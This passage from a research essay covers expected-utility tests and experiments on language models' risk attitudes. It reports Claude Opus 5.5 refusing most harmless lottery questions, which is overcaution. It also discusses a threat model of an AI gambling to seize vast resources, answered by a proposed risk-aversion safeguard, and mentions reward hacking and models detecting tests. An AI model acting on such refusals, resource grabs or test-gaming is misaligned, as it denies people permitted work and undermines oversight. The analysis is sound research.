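Such a test would also fail an agent that maximised expected utility perfectly but liked risk. Polisson, Quah and Renou devised a method that avoids this, which they named Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains, or GRID, in the 2020 journal version of their paper. The difficulty is that every budget contains infinitely many bundles, and the chosen one has to be at least as good as all of them. GRID reduces the comparisons to a finite number:

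1. List every payoff that appears in any bundle the agent bought, and add zero.
2. Form every bundle that combines two payoffs from the list. These bundles make up the grid.
3. For each purchase, find the grid bundles that the agent could have afforded. Discard any that pays no more than another affordable grid bundle on either side of the coin.
4. For each remaining alternative, write an inequality stating that the chosen bundle has at least as much expected utility, or strictly more if the alternative was cheaper.
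5. Check whether any increasing set of utility numbers satisfies all the inequalities. They are linear, so a computer can settle this quickly.

Polisson and colleagues work through an example in which an agent buys (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3). Prices that fit their example are $3 for A and $1 for B in the first purchase, $1 and $3 in the second, and $2 and $3 in the third. The payoffs on the list are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the grid has 36 bundles. For the first purchase, 18 of the other bundles were affordable, but only (1, 6) and (3, 1) survive step 3. With a fair coin they give the inequalities

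u(2) + u(4) > u(1) + u(6) and u(2) + u(4) ≥ u(3) + u(1).

The other two purchases add four more inequalities. Utilities of 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 for the six payoffs satisfy them all, so the agent passes.

Checking the grid is enough if the utility curve is flat between the listed payoffs and jumps at each one. Rounding both payoffs of any bundle in the budget down to the nearest listed amounts then leaves its utility unchanged and keeps it within the budget. So if the agent's choice is at least as good as every grid bundle in the budget, it is at least as good as every other bundle in the budget. Polisson and colleagues prove that a continuous, rising curve can replace this step-shaped one.

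These steps do not require the curve to flatten. In the solution above, the first dollar adds 1 unit of utility and the second adds 3, which would make the agent risk-seeking over very small amounts. Requiring concavity does not make the GARP test stricter, but it does restrict the choices an expected-utility maximiser can make, so an analyst can test for risk aversion separately by adding inequalities. The method also works when the odds are unknown. With two outcomes, the analyst can repeat the test for each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 and check whether the choices pass at any of them.

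### Bounds and point estimates

More than one utility curve usually fits the agent's choices. In the example, utilities of 0, 1, 3, 4, 12 and 13 satisfy the same six inequalities as the first set, although they describe a rather different agent.

The difference shows up in the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $1 or $6. In the second purchase the agent spent $9 on this gamble when it could have bought a sure $2.25, so the gamble is worth at least $2.25 to it. In the first purchase it chose an even chance of $2 or $4 although the $1-or-$6 gamble was cheaper, so that gamble is worth less than $4. The gamble's average payoff, $3.50, lies between these bounds. Under the first set of utilities the agent prefers a sure $3 to the gamble. Under the second, a curve that gives $3.50 a utility of 5 also fits the purchases, and the agent then prefers the gamble, with an expected utility of 7,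 to a sure $3.50. The three purchases therefore don't settle whether the agent is risk-averse over this gamble.

A parametric fit would hide that. Fitting the portfolio formula to the same purchases by least squares, with the odds fixed at one half, gives r of about 0.9 and a certainty equivalent of $2.54. But the precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and the fit is poor. The three purchases separately imply r values of about 1.6, 0.6 and 1.4.

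A finite set of choices only bounds the utility curve, because each choice gives an inequality and the curve can normally be bent slightly without violating any of them. More choices tighten these bounds. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives conditions under which any preference consistent with the agent's choices between pairs converges to its true preference as the number of choices grows. The main condition is that whenever the agent likes one option at least as much as another, there is a nearby pair in which it strictly prefers the first option to the second.

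Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference. *Recovering Utility* (2023) argues that a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger finite datasets without ever approaching the right one, even when the right one is identified, meaning that unlimited data could single it out. Identification therefore doesn't guarantee that the function can be estimated, though decision theorists often assume it does. The paper shows that for many standard theories, including expected utility, the problem disappears when the options are sums of money, the agent prefers more to less, and the choices are rich enough to recover the preference itself.

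Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, find that when mistakes make choices violate GARP, there is usually no best-fitting utility function among all continuous, increasing ones by standard measures of fit, because another always fits slightly better. A best-fitting function does exist for expected utility with a concave curve. For the general case, they suggest reporting only the rankings shared by all functions that fit well enough.

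### Rival explanations of caution

In the early 1950s Maurice Allais predicted that many people would violate independence. In one version of his example, people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98% chance of $500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of $500 million to a 1% chance of $100 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by 100, so an expected-utility maximiser would rank both pairs the same way. Several theories now explain such choices by letting an agent give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities, even when it knows those probabilities.

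In rank-dependent utility, due to John Quiggin (1982), the weight depends on whether an outcome is the better or the worse one. With two outcomes, the agent values a gamble at

ρ × u(worse) + (1 − ρ) × u(better),

where ρ may differ from the probability of the worse outcome. Disappointment aversion, due to Faruk Gul (1991), is a special case for gambles with two outcomes. If the worse outcome has probability q, then

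ρ = (1 + β) × q / (1 + β × q).

A positive β gives the worse outcome extra weight, a negative β gives it less, and β = 0 gives expected utility. The two theories coincide when the odds are even.

Either theory can explain the three purchases that no expected-utility maximiser would make. Suppose β = 1, which gives the worse outcome of a fair coin toss a weight of 2/3. The agent then buys equal amounts of the two securities as long as neither costs more than twice as much as the other, as in purchases 1 and 2. In purchase 3, A costs 2.5 times as much as B, so the agent buys more of B. Its best bundle is (3, 10) if r is about 0.19. The utility curve is then almost straight, and most of the agent's caution comes from the weights. An analyst who assumed expected utility and fitted the portfolio formula would estimate r at about 1.6.

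Disappointment aversion can also explain why an agent with a straight utility curve requires a 0.8 chance of success to accept the $1 coding contract. With β = 3, the agent treats a 0.2 chance of failure as if it were 0.5. Its threshold is still 0.8 at $2 stakes, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with constant absolute risk aversion and the same threshold at $1 would require 0.94.

A single portfolio can never reveal whether an investor who respects first-order stochastic dominance is maximising expected utility. *Rationalizing Investors Choice* (Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel, 2018) proves that whatever such an investor buys is also the best purchase for some risk-averse maximiser of expected utility. This holds even for an investor who seeks risk when facing losses. Many concave utility curves explain the purchase when there are finitely many equally likely outcomes, but only one does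 when the range of market outcomes is continuous, apart from the choice of units and zero. An analyst could therefore recover a unique utility curve for an investor who wasn't maximising expected utility. Detecting this requires several purchases at different prices, as in the three-purchase example.

### Results from portfolio experiments

Polisson and colleagues applied GRID to three experiments in which people divided money between two securities with known odds. In the first, which Choi and colleagues ran in 2007, 93 Berkeley undergraduates each faced 50 budgets. For 47 students the two outcomes were equally likely, and for the other 46 the probabilities were 1/3 and 2/3. Only 16 of the 93 satisfied GARP exactly, and only two fitted expected utility exactly. To allow for mistakes, the table gives the share of people whose choices fitted each theory at a CCEI of 0.9, with the index adapted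 to each theory.

| Theory | Even odds | Uneven odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any increasing utility function (GARP) | 81% | 80% |
| Utility that respects dominance | 64% | 72% |
| Rank-dependent utility | 64% | 72% |
| Disappointment aversion | 64% | 43% |
| Expected utility | 64% | 39% |
| Expected utility with risk aversion | 49% | 24% |

With even odds, everyone whose choices respected dominance at this level also fitted expected utility. Respecting dominance does not guarantee this, since only 13% of simulated random choosers who respected it also fitted expected utility. With uneven odds, 15 of the 46 people fitted rank-dependent utility but not expected utility, and only two fitted disappointment aversion but not expected utility. An experiment that uses only even odds may therefore miss people who weight probabilities unevenly.

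Of the 48 people whose choices fitted expected utility, 14 did so only with a curve that steepens somewhere. An analyst who assumed risk aversion, and so tested only concave curves, would have wrongly concluded that these 14 did not maximise expected utility.

The exact percentages depend on the measure of error. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) criticises the CCEI because shrinking budgets is a poor guide to what choices consistent with expected utility look like. But *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), which tests all the axioms of expected utility together, also finds that for most people violations of independence are small compared with violations of the more basic requirements, such as consistency and respect for dominance. *Ever Since Ellsberg* (2026) extends these tests to unknown odds and finds choices just as consistent with expected utility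 as when the odds are known. It also warns that fitting a parametric curve to the choices of someone who departs materially from the basic requirements may recover a preference that doesn't describe that person.

An experiment that Halevy, Persitz and Zrill published in 2018 gives some idea of how much a parametric curve can misrepresent people's choices. More than 90% of its 207 participants, mostly undergraduates in British Columbia, satisfied GARP at a CCEI of 0.9. Fewer than 60% fitted rank-dependent utility when Polisson and colleagues required constant relative risk aversion.

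The participants also made 1,863 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, and Polisson and colleagues used these choices to test predictions based on the portfolios. With rank-dependent utility and no restriction on the curve's shape, the portfolios implied a definite prediction for only 78 choices, and 62% of those predictions were right. Requiring a concave curve raised the number of predictions to 949, of which 53% were right. Assuming constant relative risk aversion gave a prediction for every choice, and 56% were right.

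Those figures make prediction look harder than it usually is, because Halevy and colleagues chose gambles for which two ways of fitting the parametric model gave different predictions. Polisson and colleagues ran a less contrived test on the Berkeley data. They removed one of a person's 50 purchases and checked whether the other 49 determined the choice between the removed bundle and a random alternative costing 10% less. Under rank-dependent utility with no restriction on the curve, they did in 50 of 60 trials, so that many purchases can evidently settle many choices that three purchases can't.

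Even a well-determined curve may apply only to the kind of choice it was estimated from. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates utility from language models' choices between pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. It cautions that the estimates may not describe the models' behaviour in other settings, since people's attitudes to risk also differ across domains.

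## Risk attitudes measured on gambles with stated odds

People in the portfolio experiments knew the odds of every gamble, and a researcher can likewise tell a language model the odds in the prompt. Experiments that do this give the clearest evidence of language models' risk attitudes, because a model's choices can't be affected by misjudging its own ability.

### Certainty equivalents from a price list

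Economists often find a person's certainty equivalent with a multiple price list. Each line offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount that rises from line to line. Someone who chooses the gamble over $8 but switches to the sure amount at $9 has a certainty equivalent between $8 and $9.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, adapted this method to language models for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In their basic test, published in November 2026, the model chooses between a sure amount of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The tokens are game points with no value outside the game. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the researchers ask each of the eleven questions 50 times. In most of their experiments, each question goes in a separate prompt so that the model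 can't use the rest of the list as a guide.

Repeating each line gives the percentage of trials in which the model takes the sure amount. Suppose a model never takes a sure 7 tokens or fewer, takes 8 tokens in 10 of 50 trials and 9 tokens in 40 of 50, and always takes 10 or more. Mikaelson and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to such percentages and find the sure amount at which it crosses 50%, which is 8.5 tokens here. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so this model would give up 1.5 tokens to avoid the risk.

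A risk-neutral model should score 10, yet Mikaelson and colleagues describe a score of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. They don't explain the difference, but the spacing of the grid probably accounts for it. A risk-neutral model prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, and a sure 11 tokens to the gamble. At 10 it is indifferent. If it chooses the sure amount there, its answers switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway, at 9.5.

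A model whose true certainty equivalent is 9.2 would give the same answers. The test therefore can't detect a risk premium of less than one token, which is 10% of the gamble's average payoff. The same half-step affects the benchmark's overall scores, which run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with neutrality at 0.5. On that scale, 9.5 out of 20 is 0.475, the same score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gets on bare dollar gambles that may pay nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues report that every model they tested except the small Qwen3-8B is at least slightly risk-averse on average. For the models nearest to neutral, that aversion may come entirely from settling ties in favour of the sure amount.

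### Newer models and expected value

OpenAI's full-size models have moved steadily towards risk neutrality on the token gamble, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily, and the smallest became more risk-averse between the GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 generations, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of neutral.

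GPT-4.1's score of 7.57 tokens has more than one interpretation. If we assume constant relative risk aversion and no starting wealth, the score implies a risk-aversion coefficient r of about 0.29. Linear utility fits equally well if the model gives the worse outcome a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the benchmark's even-odds gambles can't distinguish these two explanations. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid the problem by not fitting a utility function. They say earlier research doesn't support a single stable one for language models.

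They also made changes that shouldn't matter to anyone with a settled attitude to risk. They swapped the order of the options, changed the answer format, rewrote the prompt in 37 ways (one in legalese, another as a game show) and added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." Excluding the most extreme fifth of the wording changes, none of this moved the certainty equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or xAI's Grok 4.6 by as much as 0.2 tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the shifts ranged from 0.43 to 1.46 tokens. Its results also varied more when the prompt stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens against at most 0.034 for the others. Higher numbers here mean less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. One sentence in the paper describes it as substantially more stable than the other models, which is a misreading of these figures.

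Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that stability and neutrality have the same cause. A model that works out 0.5 × 20 = 10 and compares the result with the sure amount will give the same answer however the question is phrased. In line with this, the early models came closer to neutrality when they saw all eleven sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

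Better arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families on gambles set in realistic stories, and had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the older models had stated the expected value, usually correctly, and several of them chose against it because of the story more often than their successors did. Among choices that followed expected value, the share in which the model ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

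Even the newest models aren't always risk-neutral. In another test, the gambles had average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, and each paid either half or one and a half times its average. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the risk at $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. The prompt included each gamble's average payoff, so the growing caution can't have come from a failure to calculate it.

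These premiums rule out the simplest utility curves. If Opus 5 had constant absolute risk aversion, a 5% premium at $10 would imply a premium of about 48% at $1,000, close to the maximum possible. If it had constant relative risk aversion and no starting wealth, the percentage would be the same at every stake. Its behaviour falls between the two, with relative risk aversion (r) rising from about 0.4 at the lowest stakes to about 1.1 at the highest. A principal who tested the model on small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones.

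### What the payoff means to the model

Opus 5 departs from risk neutrality more than the other leading models, so its choices depend more on what is at stake and for whom. In one version of the token test, Mikaelson and colleagues told each model whether it was choosing for itself, for a person or for another AI. The table gives the certainty equivalents, where 9.5 is risk-neutral.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
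| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The other three models also showed no meaningful difference between beneficiaries. Every model that did distinguish them was most cautious when acting for a person. The model was instructed to estimate that person's preferences, and people are often risk-averse, so the middle column may reflect the model's estimate of human preferences more than any risk attitude of its own.

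Attaching a consequence to the tokens also tended to increase caution. In some prompts, the final number of tokens determined how many extra GPU cores an AI would receive, or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by about half a token when it played for its own GPU cores and by about one token when it played for its own steering. GPT-5.6 didn't react to any of the consequences.

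The largest departures came in a set of 13 realistic scenarios, and Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one, an AI system chooses between two governance frameworks. The first lets it make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. The second gives it an even chance of making either 80 or 10 of them without review, an average of 45. Opus 5 sometimes chose the first framework even when the fixed number was only 14. It noted the average of 45, but wrote that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors.

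An agent that doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it and would accept 14 whatever its attitude to risk, yet that choice would be scored as extreme risk aversion. This violates the fourth premise, that the agent responds to the stated payoffs. Mikaelson and colleagues recognise that they haven't separated a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on the good, and the autonomy scenario shows how much this can affect the measured risk attitude.

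Their pension scenario comes closer to risk aversion in the economist's sense. A fund manager chooses between a fixed return on teachers' retirement savings and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 turned down the gamble for a fixed return below its 7% average, often arguing that a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them, which amounts to a utility curve that flattens as returns rise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral in most other scenarios, were strongly risk-averse here too.

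Mikaelson and colleagues could not produce comparable results for Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused to answer so often. It refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when it was asked to choose for a person with no money involved. A refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount, and a model may refuse for reasons unrelated to risk, so these refusals don't establish the "more extreme" risk aversion that the paper's introduction describes. The pattern suggests that the wording caused them. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused these prompts.

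### Where other experiments disagree

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all twelve models it tested were risk-averse, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues found a group that was nearly risk-neutral. Each model chose between portfolios by producing a single letter, such as A or B, with no room to reason first. A model gives every possible next piece of text a score, called a logit, and the gap between the scores for A and B determines the odds of each answer. At the standard setting, a gap of 2 in favor of A means that the model would choose A about 88% of the time. Researchers can read the gap directly in models whose internal workings are public and treat it as a difference in utility, but for other models they have to estimate it from repeated answers.

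The investment setting is a plausible reason for the disagreement. Training text contains a lot of advice about prudent investing, and Mikaelson and colleagues' most risk-neutral models also became cautious in the pension scenario. A failure to do the arithmetic is a less likely reason, because the prompts state each portfolio's expected return. If one option returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, a risk-neutral model needs only to pick the higher average return. The single-letter format may add to the effect of the investment setting by preventing deliberation. It also leaves models open to irrelevant influences. Moving an option within the menu, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another.

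Differences in training also matter. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes appeared as gains or losses, and how much explanation they asked for. They correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, whose choices also depended strongly on the order of the options.

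The conversational models weren't much like people either. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42. People correlated at only 0.14 with the expected-value agent, though Ge and colleagues had deliberately chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. They also compared open models that differ mainly in their training, and suggest that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the two groups of models. For example, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics followed expected value much more closely than the general-purpose version.

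An experiment with some of the same models seems to contradict this. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked six small open models, now at least a generation or two old, to choose between randomly generated lotteries. They fitted many kinds of utility function, including a straight line, to each model's answers and tested how well the best one predicted further choices. It predicted 94% of choices for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for its Qwen counterpart, but only 74% for the mathematical Qwen model and 60% for a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models make decisions in a more complicated way.

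The test's design may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues used two types of question, and in one of them both lotteries have the same expected return. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, so no utility function could predict its choices better than a coin toss. If half the questions were of that type, a perfectly risk-neutral model would score about 75%, close to the result for the mathematical Qwen model. That wouldn't account for the 60%, but Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models sometimes got stuck and failed to answer. They rightly warn, more generally, that a fitted curve doesn't show a model's risk attitude if it predicts the model's choices badly.

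These differences did not show up on a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to assess clients, where all six models scored as having average risk tolerance. The scores also depended on the prompt. The two instruction-trained models rose to the highest category when it encouraged boldness and fell to the lowest when it encouraged caution.

In the largest comparison, *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave each of 50 models five tasks, 100 times each. In two tasks the model described its own attitude to risk, and in the other three it chose between investments. The models ranged from strongly risk-averse to risk-seeking, even within the same family, but each was fairly consistent across tasks.

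In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model should bet all $10. A model with logarithmic utility that treats the $10 as its whole wealth would bet only about 62 cents. A weakness of the task is that the amount a model bets depends on how it interprets the wording as well as on its attitude to risk. A model might take "two and a half times" to include the returned stake, in which case each dollar bet would lose 17.5 cents on average, and even a risk-neutral model should bet nothing.

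Ouyang and colleagues report that choices stayed consistent when they raised the stakes from $10 to $100 and $1,000, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues found that caution grew with the stakes. The two results are compatible because Opus 5's premium grew by only about 10 percentage points over a millionfold increase in stakes, or three or four points for a hundredfold increase such as from $10 to $1,000.

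Model generation explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. The older models in these experiments are generally more varied and further from neutral than OpenAI's and Google's recent ones. However, Ge and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in models released at about the same time. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are from the same generation and developer, but only Opus 5 reacted strongly to the scenarios. In the GLM family, the newer model is more cautious on purely numerical gambles. GLM-5.2 would take about $65 for certain instead of an even chance of $400 or nothing. Training for mathematical reasoning makes expected value easier to follow, but models such as Opus 5 evidently calculate it and then give more weight to something else.

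### Training a model to be cautious

Ouyang and colleagues think some of this caution is a side effect of alignment, the training that makes models helpful, honest and harmless. Among their 50 models, those with higher ratings for safety or ethics tended to be more risk-averse. To test whether alignment causes risk aversion, they fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and repeated the tasks. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The effect persisted even when they prompted the model to be more risk-loving.

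The caution also affected work that didn't involve a lottery. When the models forecast companies' investment spending from transcripts of earnings calls, light or moderate alignment sometimes improved accuracy, but heavy alignment made the forecasts too low. Ouyang and colleagues argue that firms can't simply correct for such biases, because no firm could anticipate all of them, much as no contract can provide for every contingency.

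Other researchers have trained risk attitudes deliberately. Wang and colleagues chose a target utility function, used it to pick between pairs of lotteries, and trained their six models on the picks. The targets included slight and moderate risk aversion, risk seeking, and a curve that treats gains and losses differently. The more successful of two methods was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the target's pick over the alternative. Afterwards the models agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new lotteries, while the target function itself would have predicted 94% to nearly 100% of the picks correctly. Showing a model up to 40 example choices in the prompt without training it didn't work. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also reports fine-tuning an open model to match chosen levels of risk tolerance with high precision.

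These results bear on the proposal to make AIs risk-averse as a safeguard, as in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. The idea is that an AI whose utility flattens quickly as its resources grow has little reason to gamble on seizing far more. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources. It can earn a second for certain by cooperating with people, or it can try to end up with a million units and keep its one unit if it fails. A risk-neutral AI would try if its chance of success exceeded about one in a million. An AI with the utility function −1/w, which is constant relative risk aversion with r = 2, would need a chance of about one half, and a larger prize would hardly lower that threshold.

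The main difficulty is that developers can train an AI only on modest stakes, but the safeguard matters most when an AI could gain an enormous amount. Choices between small lotteries don't determine the shape of the utility curve at much larger stakes. Wang and colleagues checked whether the training carried over to other settings. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, agreement with the target fell to between 71% and 94%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the trained attitudes affected answers about finance much more than answers about ethics, health, recreation and social life. None of these checks isolates the effect of higher stakes.

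In the dollar gambles, all four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose, although nobody had set out to train them to do so. A defender of the proposal could cite this trend, which is at least in the right direction. But the money was hypothetical, and even at $10 million the models would have given up no more than about a quarter of the average payoff to avoid the risk. An agent with the −1/w curve from the example would give up 25% on the same gambles, so Sonnet 5 came close to that level of caution at the highest stakes, while the other three fell well short.

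Another objection is that a risk-averse AI would be less useful, as the low investment forecasts suggest. The obvious solution is to make the AI cautious with its own resources but have it follow its principal's preferences when acting for her. Models can treat beneficiaries differently, as Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did, but both were more cautious on behalf of a person than on their own behalf, which is the opposite of what this safeguard would need.

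### From lotteries to tasks

A model needs probabilities to calculate expected value. Ge and colleagues tested what happens without them by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. Every leading model then moved away from expected value. The change was modest for the leading reasoning models but large for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. A delegated task is harder still, because the agent usually has no list of past payoffs for it.

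Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, used tasks closer to real work. Six models and 100 people steered a drone in uncertain wind, assigned levels of urgency to patients and allocated investments. The prompts didn't state the odds. In each trial, the model first rated how risky the situation was, then chose one of five actions ranging from cautious to aggressive. Sun and colleagues measured a model's risk attitude by how aggressive its choices were at a given level of reported risk, so that a model wouldn't count as more cautious merely because it rated situations as riskier.

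Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a weak correlation of 0.33 with each of the others, which could easily be chance with six models. All three rankings agree perfectly only after Sun and colleagues exclude Grok 4. A model's choices also responded more sharply to reported risk in some tasks than in others. Sun and colleagues' method also assumes that a model acts on the risk it reports.

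Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether their results predict what a model will do as an agent. They cite earlier research in which models' stated preferences were only weakly related to their behaviour, and note that models can often tell when they are being tested. They plan to check whether a model's risk profile predicts conduct such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. Until someone has checked, GPT-5.6 Sol's near-neutral score is evidence of how it answers questions about lotteries, and we would be guessing if we said it accepts a coding contract whenever it thinks its chances are better than even.

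## The coding-contract experiment

In the second of their paper's three experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered language models a series of $1 coding contracts and asked each model how likely it was to succeed. Unlike a lottery with stated odds, this required the models to judge whether they could do the task, which is the hardest part of deciding on delegated work. From the models' answers, the researchers computed a utility curve and an Arrow-Pratt coefficient for each model. The calculation applies standard theory, so its weaknesses would affect most attempts to infer a risk attitude from the tasks an agent accepts.

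### Nine contracts in a row

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python problems with automatic tests. Barkan and colleagues ran the models on these problems and kept the 271 that every model solved and the 193 that every model failed. They then listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems and filled each place with a random problem from the matching set. Every model faced the same 512 sequences except GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the sequences were ready. Barkan and colleagues therefore replaced any problem on which those two models didn't perform as expected.

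Each contract therefore has a 50% chance of being within the model's ability, regardless of the contracts before it. A model would break even on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract. A model that could predict its success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over a sequence.

For each offer, the model gave its likelihood of success as a percentage and then a yes or no, all in one short reply. If it accepted, it had one attempt at the code and was then told whether the code had passed, but it was never told whether it would have succeeded on a contract it declined. Its earlier contracts, answers and results stayed in its context, along with its running profit. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the whole problem before estimating its chances.

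Because of how the problems were chosen, risk attitude can influence decisions in this experiment only when the model is unsure which set a problem came from. A model that knew the set would accept the solvable problems and decline the rest, whether it was cautious or bold, because its chance of success would be close to 1 or close to 0. The other 676 problems, on which the models' results differed, probably included more tasks that a model could plausibly either solve or fail.

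### Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT 4.1

Barkan and colleagues found that two models responded very differently to their own results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profit rose. GPT 4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Both remained highly overconfident, although Sonnet 3.5's average stated confidence fell somewhat. GPT 4.1 became only slightly better at distinguishing problems it could solve from those it couldn't, as measured by AUROC, and Sonnet 3.5 didn't improve at all.

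Accepting fewer contracts doesn't raise profit by itself. A model that tossed a coin over each contract would also accept half of them, and would earn nothing. Because half the problems are solvable, the expected profit per offer is

½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted).

A model that accepts every problem doesn't use any ability it has to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. If it becomes choosier and accepts 70% of the solvable problems and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer, even though it is no better at telling them apart. Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way.

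GPT 4.1 had less to gain from being selective. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post that Barkan, Black and Sourbut published in July 2025, the models only estimated their chances of success, and a fixed rule determined which contracts were accepted. With equal reward and penalty and half the problems solvable, accepting whenever stated confidence exceeded 50% would have led GPT 4.1 to accept every contract and break even. The best confidence cut-off, chosen with hindsight, would have earned it about 10 cents per contract.

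The later Claude Sonnets and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, although their discrimination improved only slightly. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. Every model's average stated confidence was still above 50% at the ninth contract, although a model accepting contracts at random would have failed half of them.

Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell a lot while its stated confidence fell only a little, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as a sign of high risk aversion. But a risk-neutral model could show the same pattern. Suppose it states 95% confidence for half its offers and 55% for the rest, and accepts them all. After a few failures, it lowers the 55% to 45% and declines those offers. Its average stated confidence has fallen only from 75% to 70%, but its acceptance rate has halved. The size of the drop in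 acceptance depends on how many estimates lie just above the acceptance threshold, so averages can't distinguish such a model from a cautious one.

Barkan and colleagues seem to have changed their explanation of the improvement. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they wrote that the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 do better "by increasing their risk aversion". In the December version, they attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence. Because the models are risk-averse throughout, a modest drop in confidence makes them decline many more contracts. The earlier explanation implies that the acceptance threshold rises with experience, whereas under the later one it can stay the same while the models' estimates of their chances of success fall. Comparing the thresholds on the first and ninth contracts would help settle which explanation is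 right, but the paper estimates thresholds from offers grouped by wealth instead.

### Solving for the utility curve

Barkan and colleagues define a model's wealth, w, as its net profit so far, which lies between −$8 and $8 when an offer arrives. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the offers by the model's wealth at the time.
2. In each group, find the cut-off in stated confidence, p(w), that best separates the accepted offers from the declined ones.
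3. Treat the model as indifferent at the cut-off, so that p(w) × u(w + 1) + (1 − p(w)) × u(w − 1) = u(w).
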